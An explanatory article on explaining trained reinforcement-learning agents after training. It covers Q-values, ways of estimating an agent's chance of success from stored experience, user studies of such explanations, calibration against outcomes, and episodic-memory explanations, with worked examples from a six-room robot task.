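# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning Agents After Training: Stored Experience, Important Moments and Interestingness

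## What is a reinforcement-learning agent, and what does it mean to explain one after training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated building, and receives numerical rewards or penalties for what it has just done. Nobody shows it the right moves, but over hundreds or thousands of attempts it shifts towards whatever earned more reward and ends up with a rule for acting. Training does not produce an explanation of this rule, and if the rule is stored in a deep neural network, even the people who built the agent cannot simply read it.

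Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply the missing account. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the interest in the field to a 2017 project on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency. A later survey with the same main title (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Some methods explain the agent after it has finished learning, either by going back over its stored experience or by picking out moments of its behaviour to show people.

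### A robot, six rooms and a table

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot to find a table in a set-up small enough to work through by hand. The robot starts in room 0 and the table is in room 5. Two symmetrical routes join them, each through two middle rooms. Every middle room also has an exit off the floor, from which the robot cannot return. The robot can go through the door on its left or the one on its right, or stay where it is.

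The *state* is the room the robot is in, and the *actions* are the three things it can do there. The *reward* is +1 for reaching the table, −1 for leaving by an exit and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run from room 0 to the table or an exit. A *trace*, which many papers call a trajectory, is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards of an episode. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. Some policies always give the same action in a given room, while others give each action a probability.

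A *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much the robot cares about reward that comes late. Here γ is 0.9, so a reward that arrives one move later counts for nine-tenths as much. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes that action there and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the robot always takes the shortest route after its first move. If it leaves room 0 by the left door, it reaches the table on its third move and collects 0, 0 and 1:

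Q(room 0, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81

If it first stays put, the table comes one move later:

Q(room 0, stay) = 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729

So the robot should go. The difference between the Q-values is larger in the last room before the table, where the door to the table has a Q-value of 1 and the exit has −1. The *state value*, written V, is the same kind of estimate for the state as a whole. If the robot always takes the best action, V equals the largest Q-value available in that state, so V(room 0) is 0.81.

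Those figures are for a perfect learner, but a robot that learns from experience has only estimates. A later study, *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022), gives the robot's Q-values in the starting room as 0.744 for left and 0.621 for right, although the two routes mirror each other. The gap probably arose because the robot happened to explore one way more than the other.

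It is true that this robot went left because left had the highest Q-value, but that only restates the rule the robot follows everywhere. The Q-value also means little outside the reward scheme. Multiplying every reward by 5,000 multiplies every Q-value by 5,000, but a robot that always picks the highest one still takes exactly the same route. Even a specialist cannot work out the chance of success from a Q-value alone. A certain success three moves away is worth 0.81, and so is a gamble that reaches the table on the next move with probability 0.905 and otherwise goes out by an exit, because 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81.

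Laypeople seem to find Q-values useless. Cruz and colleagues showed online participants a robot's action, followed by a randomly chosen explanation that used either a Q-value or the robot's estimated chance of reaching its goal. Of the 183 people whose answers they analysed, 84 rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 0 to 2 out of 10. On average, this group rated the usefulness of the Q-value explanations at 1.94 out of 10 and the probability explanations at 7.56. Among the 22 who rated their knowledge at 8 or above, the averages were 7.33 and 8.36. The ratings are good evidence that laypeople don't find Q-values useful, but participants never had to use the explanations, so the ratings are poor evidence that anyone understood the percentages correctly.

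Delayed reward makes matters worse because the reward that justifies an early action comes only later. After each move, the robot shifts that move's Q-value a fixed fraction of the way, 0.3 in this experiment, towards the reward it has just received plus 0.9 times the Q-value of its next move. Suppose all Q-values start at zero and the robot reaches the table three times running by the same route. The first success raises only the last move, to 0.3. The second raises the middle move to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081. The move through the first door stays at zero until the third success, which raises it to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.081, or about 0.022. The robot goes through that door to reach a table on the far side of the building, but all it has stored for the move is 0.022. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that learning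 itself loses the "why" as the policy settles, and that a very important action may never have earned a reward directly.

### Explaining afterwards, or building something readable

An *intrinsically interpretable* policy is readable from the start, for instance because it is a small decision tree, a set of rules or an equation. A *post-hoc explanation* accounts for the agent's behaviour from outside, usually after training, without changing the policy. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Puiutta and Veith, post-hoc methods usually keep the original model's accuracy but make it harder to find a simple and satisfying explanation.

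In a halfway case, a researcher trains a decision tree to imitate the network and then shows people the tree. The tree is readable, but as Milani and colleagues point out, it only approximates the network. It is also trained only on states from the example runs, so in a new situation it may choose a different action from the network, and a person who has studied the tree would have no warning.

Explanations can also be *local*, covering one decision, or *global*, covering the whole policy. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the saliency map as an example of a local explanation. It is a picture that highlights the parts of the state that contributed to one action. The imitating decision tree is global, and so is a selection of short clips meant to convey the whole policy. Neither kind can replace the other. For example, someone who knows why the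 robot left room 0 by the left door still doesn't know whether it will take the exit in room 3.

Saulières finds no agreed way of sorting the methods, and adds a third target of explanation between these two, a particular sequence of actions. Milani and colleagues sort methods by the part of the learning problem that an explanation draws on. They put methods based on stored episodes under the learning process, and methods that select clips under long-term behaviour. In practice, a user needs to know which claims about the agent an explanation can support, and people most often want to claim that the agent can do something.

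### What a claim about capability has to contain

A usable claim about what an agent can do names a part of the task, the conditions, and a rate of success. "The robot can find the table" is too loose to check because it gives no conditions or rate. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, give the example of a simulated self-driving car that must detect 99% of obstacles in time to avoid them when it is sunny. Without the weather condition, the requirement would also cover night driving, which may be a very different task. The 99% rate sets how many obstacles the car can miss and still meet the requirement.

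Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, write such claims in a formal language. Each capability has a name, the preconditions that must hold before the agent can use it, and its possible effects with their probabilities. Their café robot can pick up an item if its arm is empty, it has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. It then ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, ends up without charge with probability 0.2, and stays as it was with probability 0.1. Listing the two failures separately is useful because the robot can try again if nothing changed, but if it lost its charge it no longer meets the preconditions.

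A *capability* is a part of the task, or a condition, in which the agent reliably succeeds, and a *limitation* is one in which it reliably fails. A single run is not enough to establish either. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), which concerns the evaluation of AI models more generally, treats one failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis. Even an agent that has succeeded in 20 episodes out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14%, by the usual 95% standard.

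Average scores leave out the conditions, which are most of the claim's content. Suppose two robots each run 100 episodes of the table task, and in 20 of each robot's episodes someone has closed a door along the way.

| Condition | Episodes | Successes, robot A | Successes, robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doors open | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| One door closed | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Robots A and B both reach their destination in 80% of episodes. A fails whenever it meets a closed door, while B fails one time in five regardless of the doors. In a building where half the episodes involve a closed door, A's success rate would drop to 50% and B's would stay at 80%. Judging by these results, A's owner could get it to arrive every time by propping the doors open, but B's owner has no similar fix.

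Real evaluations show the same pattern. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of software agents on Apple desktop computers, an agent that used OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 scored 97.7% on file operations and 55.0% on research tasks. An average can also hide the difference between tasks a model can't do and tasks it can't do reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with ten tasks and a pass rate of 60%. In one version, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. In another, it solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on every attempt. Even a rising average can hide a new limitation, so *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends reporting enough detail on individual tasks to show which ones got worse.

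### What it will do, why, and how well

People who ask for an explanation may want a prediction of what the agent will do, a reason why it does it, or an estimate of how well it will do. An explanation that provides one of these may not provide the others. One example is an agent that Sequeira and Gervasio trained on Frogger, a video game in which the player guides frogs across a busy road and then over a river, on floating logs, to lilypads on the far side. The researchers gave most agents a penalty of 200 for dying in the river, but they gave this agent, which they named Fear-water, a penalty of 10,000, twice the reward for reaching a lilypad.

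After a few minutes of watching Fear-water, an observer can easily predict what it will do. It crosses the road, reaches the grass by the river and never jumps. Judging how well it performs requires counting outcomes. In 2,000 test episodes, cars killed it 3,604 times, it ran out of moves 2,396 times, and it never finished a level. It also never died in the river, so measuring river skill by deaths there would rank it above the best agent in the study, which drowned 2,395 times.

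The clips and the counts don't show why the frog behaves as it does. The fault lay in the penalty, and the frog had the same vision as the best agent, but a viewer might well suppose that it cannot see the logs and recommend better sensors. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) point out in *IxDRL* that a trained agent's policy picks an action at every step and testing produces statistics on performance, but nobody can retrieve the reasons for those actions from the agent's model. Milani and colleagues warn that systems that learn from human examples to put an agent's actions into words can give explanations that are plausible but not valid, and that the trust these explanations win has no basis in how the agent decides.

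### Data from training and data from afterwards

Any method that works from an agent's experience depends on when that experience was recorded. During training, the agent makes many moves partly at random to find out what they lead to, and its policy keeps changing. After training, researchers usually hold the policy fixed, turn the random exploration down or off, and run the agent again. Records from these later runs are called test data. The term is looser here than in the rest of machine learning, where test data are examples the system has not seen before, because a trained agent often runs its test episodes in the same environment where it learned.

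The two records can give very different figures for the same agent. For example, an agent might succeed in 20% of its first 500 training episodes and 90% of its next 500. Its success rate over the full training record is 55%, which doesn't match its performance either early in training or at the end. This matters for Cruz and colleagues' method, in which the robot counts its successes from the first training episode onwards. IxDRL avoids the problem by collecting traces only from the trained agent, which it runs several times from different starting conditions.

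Sequeira and Gervasio argue that training records preserve the difficulties an agent met while learning, whereas records made after training better represent the learned policy. Fear-water's test episodes, for example, contain no falls into the river, but the agent must have fallen in during training, since that is how it came to rate the jump so low. In the Frogger study, the researchers computed statistics over 2,000 training and 2,000 test episodes, but took video clips only from the test episodes so that viewers would not mistake errors made during exploration for lasting limitations.

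## How can an agent's record of past episodes be turned into a chance of success?

In *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019) proposed that agents explain their actions using the *probability of success*, the chance that the agent completes its task after taking a given action in a given state. If an agent has taken an action in a state 50 times and gone on to complete its task 41 times, the estimate is 82%. People can understand this figure without knowing what a Q-value is. The agent can give one such figure to answer "why did you go down?" and compare two to answer "why didn't you go left?". In 2020, Cruz and colleagues added two ways to estimate the probability that need fewer computing resources. The agent either learns it in a table alongside its Q-values or calculates it directly from a Q-value with a formula.

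### Counting visits

The counting method uses an *experience memory*, which its authors call an episodic memory: a stored list of the agent's moves, each recorded as a state and the action taken there. It also keeps two tables with an entry for every pair of a state and an action. One table holds the number of times the agent has made that move. The other holds the number of times it made the move in an episode that ended in success. During training, the program does the following:

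1. At the start of an episode, it empties the list.
2. After each move, it adds the state and action to the list and adds one to that pair's total visits.
3. If the episode ends at the goal, it goes through the list and adds one to the successful visits of every pair on it. If the episode ends in failure, it adds nothing.
4. It divides each pair's successful visits by its total visits.

Suppose the robot from the six-room task goes left from room 0 and reaches the table. Every move on its route now has one success in one visit. In the next episode, it goes left again but takes the exit from room 1. Going left from room 0 now has one success in two visits, or 50%, and taking the exit has no successes in one visit. The estimated chance of success for going left from room 0 rises above zero after one success, whereas the Q-value for that move stays at zero until the third success. However, the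 method keeps only totals, so it cannot identify the past episode behind a decision.

Cruz and colleagues calculate the memory needed by multiplying the number of states, the actions per state, the average length of an episode and the number of episodes. For six rooms, three actions and 300 episodes of five moves, the result is 27,000. The algorithm in their paper needs far less, because it empties the list at the start of every episode and keeps only two tables of 18 entries besides. The larger obstacle is the number of states. A robot that sees through a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so nearly every state-action pair would have one visit and a score of either 0% or 100%.

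### Old failures in the count

Suppose the robot goes left from room 0 ten times early in training and reaches the table only three times, because it keeps taking exits further on. It then learns the route, goes left 40 more times and succeeds 38 times. The count gives 41 successes in 50 visits, or 82%, but the robot's current policy succeeds 95% of the time. More training corrects the figure slowly. If the robot kept succeeding 95% of the time, it would have to go left another 600 times before the count reached 94%.

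The error can be permanent for an action the robot has given up. If it never goes left again after those first ten visits, the count-based estimate stays at 30%, even if the robot later enters the rooms beyond through another door and learns its way around them. People who ask "why didn't you go left?" are usually asking about an action like this.

The remedy is to freeze the policy and count successes again in new runs. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), which concerns the confidence of language models, estimates the chance of success by drawing several independent answers from a frozen model and taking the share that are correct. On average this share equals the true chance of success, but only for that frozen model. To do the same for the robot, someone would have to make it take the left door, let it carry on under its frozen policy, and repeat, counting how often it succeeds.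 If the true rate is 95%, an estimate from 40 runs will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, and it takes some 475 runs to bring that down to 1 point. These runs are easy to do in a simulator but slow with a real robot.

Repeated visits within an episode cause a smaller problem. If the robot stays in room 0 five times and then ends up at an exit, staying has five failed visits. If it stays once in the next episode and reaches the table, the count is one success in six, or 17%, although half of the episodes succeeded. With a fixed policy and many episodes, the repeats even out because the odds after each visit are the same however often the robot has been there before. They may not even out during training, because a robot that hasn't yet learned the way wanders more, and its long failed episodes add more visits. Repeats also make the evidence look stronger than it is, since those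 six visits came from only two episodes.

### Learning the chance of success

The learned success table replaces the count with an estimate that the robot adjusts after every move. If the robot takes action a in state s, arrives in state s′ and chooses action a′ there, the update is:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α × [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

α is the learning rate, 0.3 as for the Q-values. The success flag φ is 1 if the move completed the task and 0 otherwise. It replaces the reward, so penalties and bonuses no longer affect the result. There is no discount factor, so a success ten moves away counts as much as one on the next move. The method stores one extra number per pair, or 18 for the six rooms.

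The learned estimates in this table give older outcomes less weight. For the last move before the table or an exit, each new outcome gets a weight of 0.3 and multiplies all earlier weights by 0.7, so an outcome from ten visits ago has a weight below 1%. The early failures that held the count down to 82% would soon have little effect. But the estimates are noisy, because one failure lowers an estimate of 95% to 66.5%. They also rise slowly at first. After three successes in three episodes by the same route, the count for the first door is 100%, but the learned estimate is only 2.7%.

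*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proves that one-step updates can recover the chance of eventual success from outcomes known only at the end of an episode. The proof assumes ideal updates, which average over everything that might happen next. By contrast, each update to the robot's table moves an estimate 30% of the way towards what happened most recently.

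### Converting a Q-value

The *Q-value transformation*, which its authors call introspection-based, needs no extra table. The derivation starts from a task with a single reward, R, at the end. If γ is the discount factor and the agent has to apply it n times before the reward arrives, then Q ≈ R × γⁿ. Solving for n gives an estimate of the number of steps to the goal:

n ≈ log_γ(Q / R)

Cruz and colleagues then turned this distance into a percentage. They chose a logarithmic curve because it fitted the behaviour of the counted and learned estimates, and scaled and shifted it into a plausible range:

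P = (1 − σ) × [½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1]

The term σ stands for randomness in the environment, and the program replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. With γ at 0.9 and no randomness, Q / R is 0.9ⁿ. The base-10 logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.046, and half of that is −0.023, so the whole formula reduces to:

P ≈ 1 − 0.023n

Each step to the goal therefore lowers the estimated chance of success by 2.3 percentage points, whether or not anything can go wrong on that step. A robot that is certain to arrive after 20 steps gets an estimate of 54%. The same robot trained with a discount factor of 0.99 would get 96% for the same route, although its risk of failure is zero in both cases.

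The formula also gives equal scores to unequal risks. The certain success three moves away and the gamble with a 90.5% chance of reaching the table, described earlier, both have a Q-value of 0.81, so the formula gives both a 95.4% chance of success. The result also depends on the penalty for failure. Suppose the next move is equally likely to lead to the table or to an exit, so the true chance of success is 50%. The formula gives 0% if the exit penalty is −1, which makes the Q-value 0, and 85% if there is no penalty, which makes the Q-value 0.5.

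Negative Q-values are common, but they have no logarithm. Cruz (2023), in *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, reports Q-values for the starting square of the 2019 study's grid world of −0.181 for down, −0.411 for right and −0.998 for both up and left, so the formula can't be used for any of the four actions. The chances of success counted from the agent's record were 73.6% for down, 65.6% for right and 0% for both up and left.

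The method also treats randomness crudely. It applies the factor (1 − σ) once, however many moves remain, so with σ at 0.1 no action can score above 90%. The robot also learned its Q-values in the same unpredictable environment, so randomness has already lowered them, and the factor reduces the estimate again for the same reason.

The formula's result rises with the Q-value, so it ranks actions in the same order as the Q-values do, except for ties at 0% and 100%. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies models that score the steps of a language model's reasoning, notes that this kind of conversion preserves the ranking but changes the *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed success rates. The formula adds only a percentage to the Q-value, and that percentage needs checking against observed success rates.

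### Results in the six rooms

Cruz and colleagues trained 20 robots for 300 episodes and averaged the results. After 50 episodes, the chance of success from room 0, estimated from counts, was 48.09% for going left, 70.46% for going right and 64.24% for staying put. A robot could explain that it went right because going right gave it the best chance of success. In a second version of the task, each move had a 10% chance of ending somewhere other than intended. After 50 episodes of this version, the robots favoured left, with chances of 68.99% for left, 51.02% for right and 58.65% for staying put.

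The two routes mirror each other, so neither is more dangerous. The researchers attributed the switch to which way the robots happened to explore first. Part of the gap is real, because a robot that has seldom gone left is more likely to enter an exit there by mistake. But a person who hears 48% against 70% will probably conclude that the left route itself is riskier, when the robot is only less familiar with it.

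The researchers tested the estimates that need fewer resources by measuring their mean squared error (the average of the squared differences) against the count. As a control, they also measured the error of a copy of the count with 20% random noise added.

| Task and estimate | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness: learned table | 0.0117 | 0.0110 | 0.0178 |
| No randomness: Q-value transformation | 0.0095 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |
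| No randomness: noisy count | 0.0187 | 0.0245 | 0.0226 |
| 10% randomness: learned table | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0161 |
| 10% randomness: Q-value transformation | 0.0058 | 0.0068 | 0.0045 |
| 10% randomness: noisy count | 0.0271 | 0.0166 | 0.0218 |

After taking square roots, the transformation typically differed from the count by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the learned table differed from it by 10 to 13. In one of the six comparisons, going right with randomness, the deliberately spoiled count was closer to the unspoiled count than the learned table was.

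The errors measure how closely each estimate agrees with the count, which is itself out of date, so the transformation's lower error doesn't show that it is more accurate. In the earlier example, the correct estimate of 95% would differ from the count's 82% by 0.13, giving a squared error of 0.0169, about the same as the learned table's error in the random version. The transformation also uses a curve that the researchers picked to fit the other estimates. All three figures start low and rise as the robot learns, so they would correlate even if they measured different things.

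When the task included randomness, the learned estimates ended slightly above the counted ones. Cruz and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing discount factor, but the count has no discount either. A more likely reason is that early failures gradually lose their effect on the learned table as it is updated, while the count still includes them.

Room 1 is a better test because its layout limits the possible answers. The left door is an exit, and in the random version it leads off the floor nine times in ten, so the chance of success can't exceed 10%. The count gave 4.76%, which is within that limit, but the learned table gave 14.60% and the transformation 22.67%. Applying the transformation's formula to the average Q-value printed for this move, 0.1202, would give 48.6%. The printed 22.67% may be lower because it was averaged over robots, some of which would have had negative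 Q-values and scored zero. For the door that leads on towards the table, a move the robots made often, the three estimates were much closer, at 86.91%, 93.75% and 85.93% in the same order.

### When every action scores alike

By episode 300, left, right and staying had converged to similar values under all three methods, so the probability of success no longer explained the robot's choice. If a robot knows the way, staying in room 0 for one more move delays its arrival but doesn't make it any less likely to arrive.

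The Q-values reflect the delay: 0.81 for leaving and 0.729 for staying. The transformation turns these into 95.4% and 93.1%, which makes one wasted move look like a 2.3-point increase in the risk of failure. The 2019 method could give a better answer, because Cruz and colleagues also had the agent report how many moves it needed to reach the goal. The robot could then say that both actions would succeed and that leaving at once would take one move fewer. It would report no difference between left and right.

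### Partial rewards and sub-tasks

Cruz and colleagues also tried the transformation on a robot arm that sorts six objects from a central table onto two side tables. The arm works from camera images, which rules out using a count or a table. After 300 episodes, the formula gave an average chance across ten agents of 59% for sorting every object if the arm first grabbed one, and 38% if it first moved left.

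This task doesn't fit the assumption that the only reward comes at the end. The arm earns 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the sixth, a total of 3. Sorting an object wrongly subtracts 1 and ends the episode, and every move after the eighteenth subtracts 0.01. The published percentages roughly fit an R of 3. With that R, an arm that never made a mistake and earned a reward every third move would start with a Q-value of about 1.12 and a stated chance of 79%. An arm that always sorted two objects and then did nothing for the rest of the episode would get about 63%, which is higher than the 59% for the trained arms even though it would never finish the task.

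The gap between 59% and 38% also seems too large. Moving the empty arm to the left does no lasting harm and should waste only a move or two, which by the formula lowers the chance of success by less than 5 points. The rest of the gap may come from poorly learned Q-values for an unusual opening, or from a policy that chooses poor moves after such an opening.

When a task is split into sub-tasks, their separate chances of success have to be combined to get one for the whole task. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, applied the count to a spaceship on a grid of 100 squares. The ship has to escape an area of black holes, fetch a shield and then reach a wormhole. The researchers trained the agent on each stage separately, over 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 episodes, and kept a separate count for each. They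 then averaged the three tables to get a "global" chance of completing the mission.

If every stage of a task must succeed, the chance of completing the task is the product of the stages' chances, not their average. With chances of 90%, 90% and 30%, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24%, while the average is 70%. For a move in the first stage, the chance of success is therefore the move's chance of completing that stage, multiplied by the chances of completing the other two from their starting points.

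The counts for the separate stages also reflect the agent's exploration. On one square near the black holes, moving down had a 60% chance of escape according to the counts, even though a second move down leads straight to safety. The best route the agent had found uses both moves, and an agent that followed it would escape every time. But Muñoz and colleagues set the exploration parameter at 0.7. In the usual convention, that means seven moves in ten were random, so the 60% describes an agent that often entered a black hole by chance.

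### Tasks without a clear end

*Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment* (Portugal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) applied the learned estimate and the transformation to a car-racing game, with a second neural network replacing the learned table. After 500 episodes, the second network put the average chance of completing the track at about 75%, while the transformation put it at about 62%. Only a count of completed laps could show which estimate was closer. The printed algorithm trains the second network on discounted game rewards rather than a success flag, so it is doubtful that the 75% is a probability of success. The transformation saved little memory because the stored images took up most of the space. The computer's memory was 93% full with the transformation and 98% full with the second network.

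Some tasks have no final reward to put in the formula. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) replaced it with the largest reward available in any single step. Their agents played Space Invaders. The average Q-values for the opening position were between 6.85 and 7.15, and the reported chances of success were between 67.8% and 68.8%.

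Those percentages are consistent with a largest reward of 30 points, for a ship in the top row. The game also has an occasional extra ship worth 200 points, and using 200 in the formula would give about 27%. All nine agents, however, learned to destroy the whole swarm. Ayala and colleagues noted that the actions barely differed, which makes "why not?" questions hard to answer, and suggested that the agent could complete the task whatever its first move.

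Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, dealt with the negative Q-values by rescaling the Q-values in each state before applying the formula. They set the highest value observed in each state to just below the maximum reward. They trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox in a square 40 metres wide. Near one corner, the formula gave moving left a 97% chance of success and moving right, towards the boundary, 88%.

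The rescaling removes any information the Q-values gave about overall performance. A poor agent with Q-values between −60 and −50 in some state gets the same percentages as a good one with values between 80 and 90. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that the method may still give a high chance of success for an agent that has failed to learn the task. This is a serious defect in an explanation, because people most need to know when the agent has failed.

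### What people made of the percentages

Cruz and colleagues recruited 228people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk for their 2022 user evaluation, whose main ratings appear above. They excluded about a fifth of them for finishing in less than five minutes. Each participant judged eight explanations, two for each of four scenarios: a grid-world island, the six rooms, the sorting arm and a real robot walking the room task. For each explanation, participants saw the situation before and after a move, a question to the robot and the robot's answer.

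Half of the explanations covered only the action taken, and half compared it with an alternative. Participants with little knowledge of machine learning preferred the comparisons, rating those that used probabilities 7.88 on average, against 7.25 for explanations of a single action. Experts slightly preferred the single-action explanations, rating them 8.58 against 8.15 for the comparisons. The statistical tests compared each set of ratings with 5, the middle of the scale. They did not compare the probability explanations with the Q-value explanations. The gap among non-experts is so large that chance is an unlikely cause, but chance could more easily explain the smaller differences.

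One of the probabilities that participants saw appears to be wrong. In the real-robot scenario, the robot said that moving left had a Q-value of 0.744 or, in the other version, a 95.8% chance of reaching the table. The reward for reaching the table is 1, so the formula gives 93.58%. Someone may have dropped the 3. The 89.7% for moving right, from a Q-value of 0.621, is correct. The 2020 paper also gives 95.8%. The error widens the gap between the two symmetrical routes from 3.9 to 6.1 percentage points.

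A second figure, for the sorting arm, looks worse. A Q-value of 0.237 appears beside a 55.1% chance of success, but with R at 3 the formula gives 44.9%, which is 100% minus the printed number.

Participants had no way of noticing the problem with the 95.8%, and their ratings of the comparison containing it were among the most clearly positive of the eight. People can find a percentage useful even when it is wrong. Cruz and colleagues warned in 2020 that a coherent but incorrect explanation could lead someone to trust it without justification and make a dangerous decision.

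### Checking the percentages against outcomes

More recent work on robots compares predicted chances of success with what the robot then does. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, studied policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They ran each policy after training, recorded whether each episode succeeded, and trained a predictor to estimate the outcome during an episode. Because the records came from the finished policy, they contained no failures from earlier in training.

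Their measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where success is 1, failure is 0, and a lower score is better. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, predicting 95% has an expected score of 0.0475, because individual outcomes still vary. Predicting 82%, as the count does, would score 0.0644. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that when success is the only reward, the policy's own value function is the best possible predictor under this score. The learned success table of 2020 was an attempt to estimate the same quantity.

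The researchers trained their predictor with the same kind of step-by-step update, and in every setting it beat conventional predictors, which are trained on final outcomes. They also used its estimates to choose among several moves proposed by a policy called OpenVLA, which raised the policy's success rate on a set of simulated tasks by 15%.

Estimating an agent's chance of success requires records of outcomes, because a policy's confidence in its next action can be unrelated to its chance of success. A policy that picks at random between two equally good actions gives each a probability of 50% and can still succeed every time. The estimate also needs to distinguish between episodes, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. A predictor that always outputs the policy's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but it can't show that a particular episode is going badly.

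*VLAConf* (2026) describes a simple way to convert a score that isn't a probability into a chance of success. The method measures how unlike past successes the current situation is, then fits a curve from this measure to the chance of success, using a small set of runs with known outcomes. The same could be done for Q-values by running the trained robot a few dozen times, recording the Q-values and results, and fitting a curve to them instead of using the fixed logarithm. This curve still couldn't distinguish a safe long route from a risky short one with the same Q-value, but its percentages would match the robot's average results.

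*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares a policy's uncertainty on each task with its measured success rate, mainly by rank correlation. Rank correlation measures only whether the policy fails more often on tasks where it is more uncertain, so a perfect score doesn't show that predicted chances of success are accurate. For example, predictions of 99%, 98% and 97% would get a perfect score on tasks where the robot succeeded 60%, 40% and 20% of the time.

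## Which past experiences lie behind a particular decision?

Someone who asks the robot why it went left may want to know which earlier runs it learned this from. A success count can't identify those runs, because it keeps only totals. Other methods point to stored experience, but they differ in how that experience relates to the decision. The agent may have consulted it while choosing, it may only resemble the present situation, or it may have changed what the agent learned, so that without it the agent would now act differently. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a driver who brakes at a junction may have braked at a similar junction last week, but have learned the habit from an accident on a motorway years ago.

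### A memory that the agent consults

Most agents built on deep networks consult no stored experiences after training. Their past experiences affect decisions only through the network's weights, which were adjusted during training. Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, studied an agent that combines a deep network with an episodic memory, which the agent uses in making decisions rather than keeping as a separate log. The design follows a theory of the brain in which the neocortex learns slowly and generalises while the hippocampus quickly stores individual events.

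The memory is a *self-organising map*, a limited set of units that each hold one state and an estimate of its value. During training, the units shift towards states the agent visits, and they shift furthest where the network's value estimate is most wrong. The map therefore fills with states whose values the network estimates poorly, such as squares that look much like their neighbours but carry a very different reward.

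In each new state, the agent finds the unit whose stored state is closest. The distance d to that unit sets a weight, β, which decides how far the agent relies on the memory:

β = exp(−d)

V = β × V(memory) + (1 − β) × V(network)

If the stored state matches the current state exactly, the memory's weight, β, is 1 and the estimate uses only the memory value. At a distance of 0.2, β is 0.82, so a memory value of 0.6 and a network value of −0.1 combine to give 0.47. At a distance of 3, β is 0.05 and the estimate comes almost entirely from the network.

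To get an explanation, the researchers run the trained agent through one episode with learning switched off. At every step they record the closest memory, its value, its weight and the action taken. They drop the steps where the weight was below 0.5, and if a memory appears more than once, they keep only the step where its weight was highest. This leaves a short list of states and actions in the order the agent met them. With the formula above, a weight of 0.5 means a distance of about 0.69. In a grid where neighbouring squares are 1 apart, a memory is listed only if the agent came within a square of it.

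One test task was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In one run, the car started fairly near the goal, and the list showed a single push backwards followed by pushes forwards. In another, the same agent started further away, and the list showed more swings. Each list describes only one episode, so someone who saw only the first would underestimate what the agent can do.

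The list is good evidence of which memories the agent relied on, but a memory can have a weight of 0.9 and still make no difference, because the network alone would have led to the same action. The map stores only states and values, so the actions on the list come from the test run. An entry that shows the action "left" therefore doesn't mean that the agent remembered going left there before. It is also impossible to trace an entry to a particular episode, because each unit's stored state keeps changing during training and may end up as a blend of several visits.

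The link to the decision is even weaker in versions of the agent that learn a separate policy, because the combined value only trains that policy and does not directly pick the action. The mountain car task probably needed such a version, since the force on the car can take any value between −1 and 1.

### What the lists did for new learners

Blakeman and Mareschal tested the lists by giving them to untrained agents. Whenever a new agent came close enough to a listed state, it used the listed action and value instead of its own. The main task was a grid in which each move subtracted 0.05 from the reward, certain squares subtracted 1, and reaching the goal added 1. They trained 12 agents for 1,000 episodes on each of two grids and took the list from the best one.

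New agents that received this list solved both grids in about 250 episodes. The original agents had started by moving entirely at random and reduced their random moves to one in ten over the first 200 episodes. If the new agents followed the same schedule, they solved the grids almost as soon as their random moves fell to that level. Lists taken from earlier in the best agent's training also led to fast learning, but the agents that used them usually performed worse in the end.

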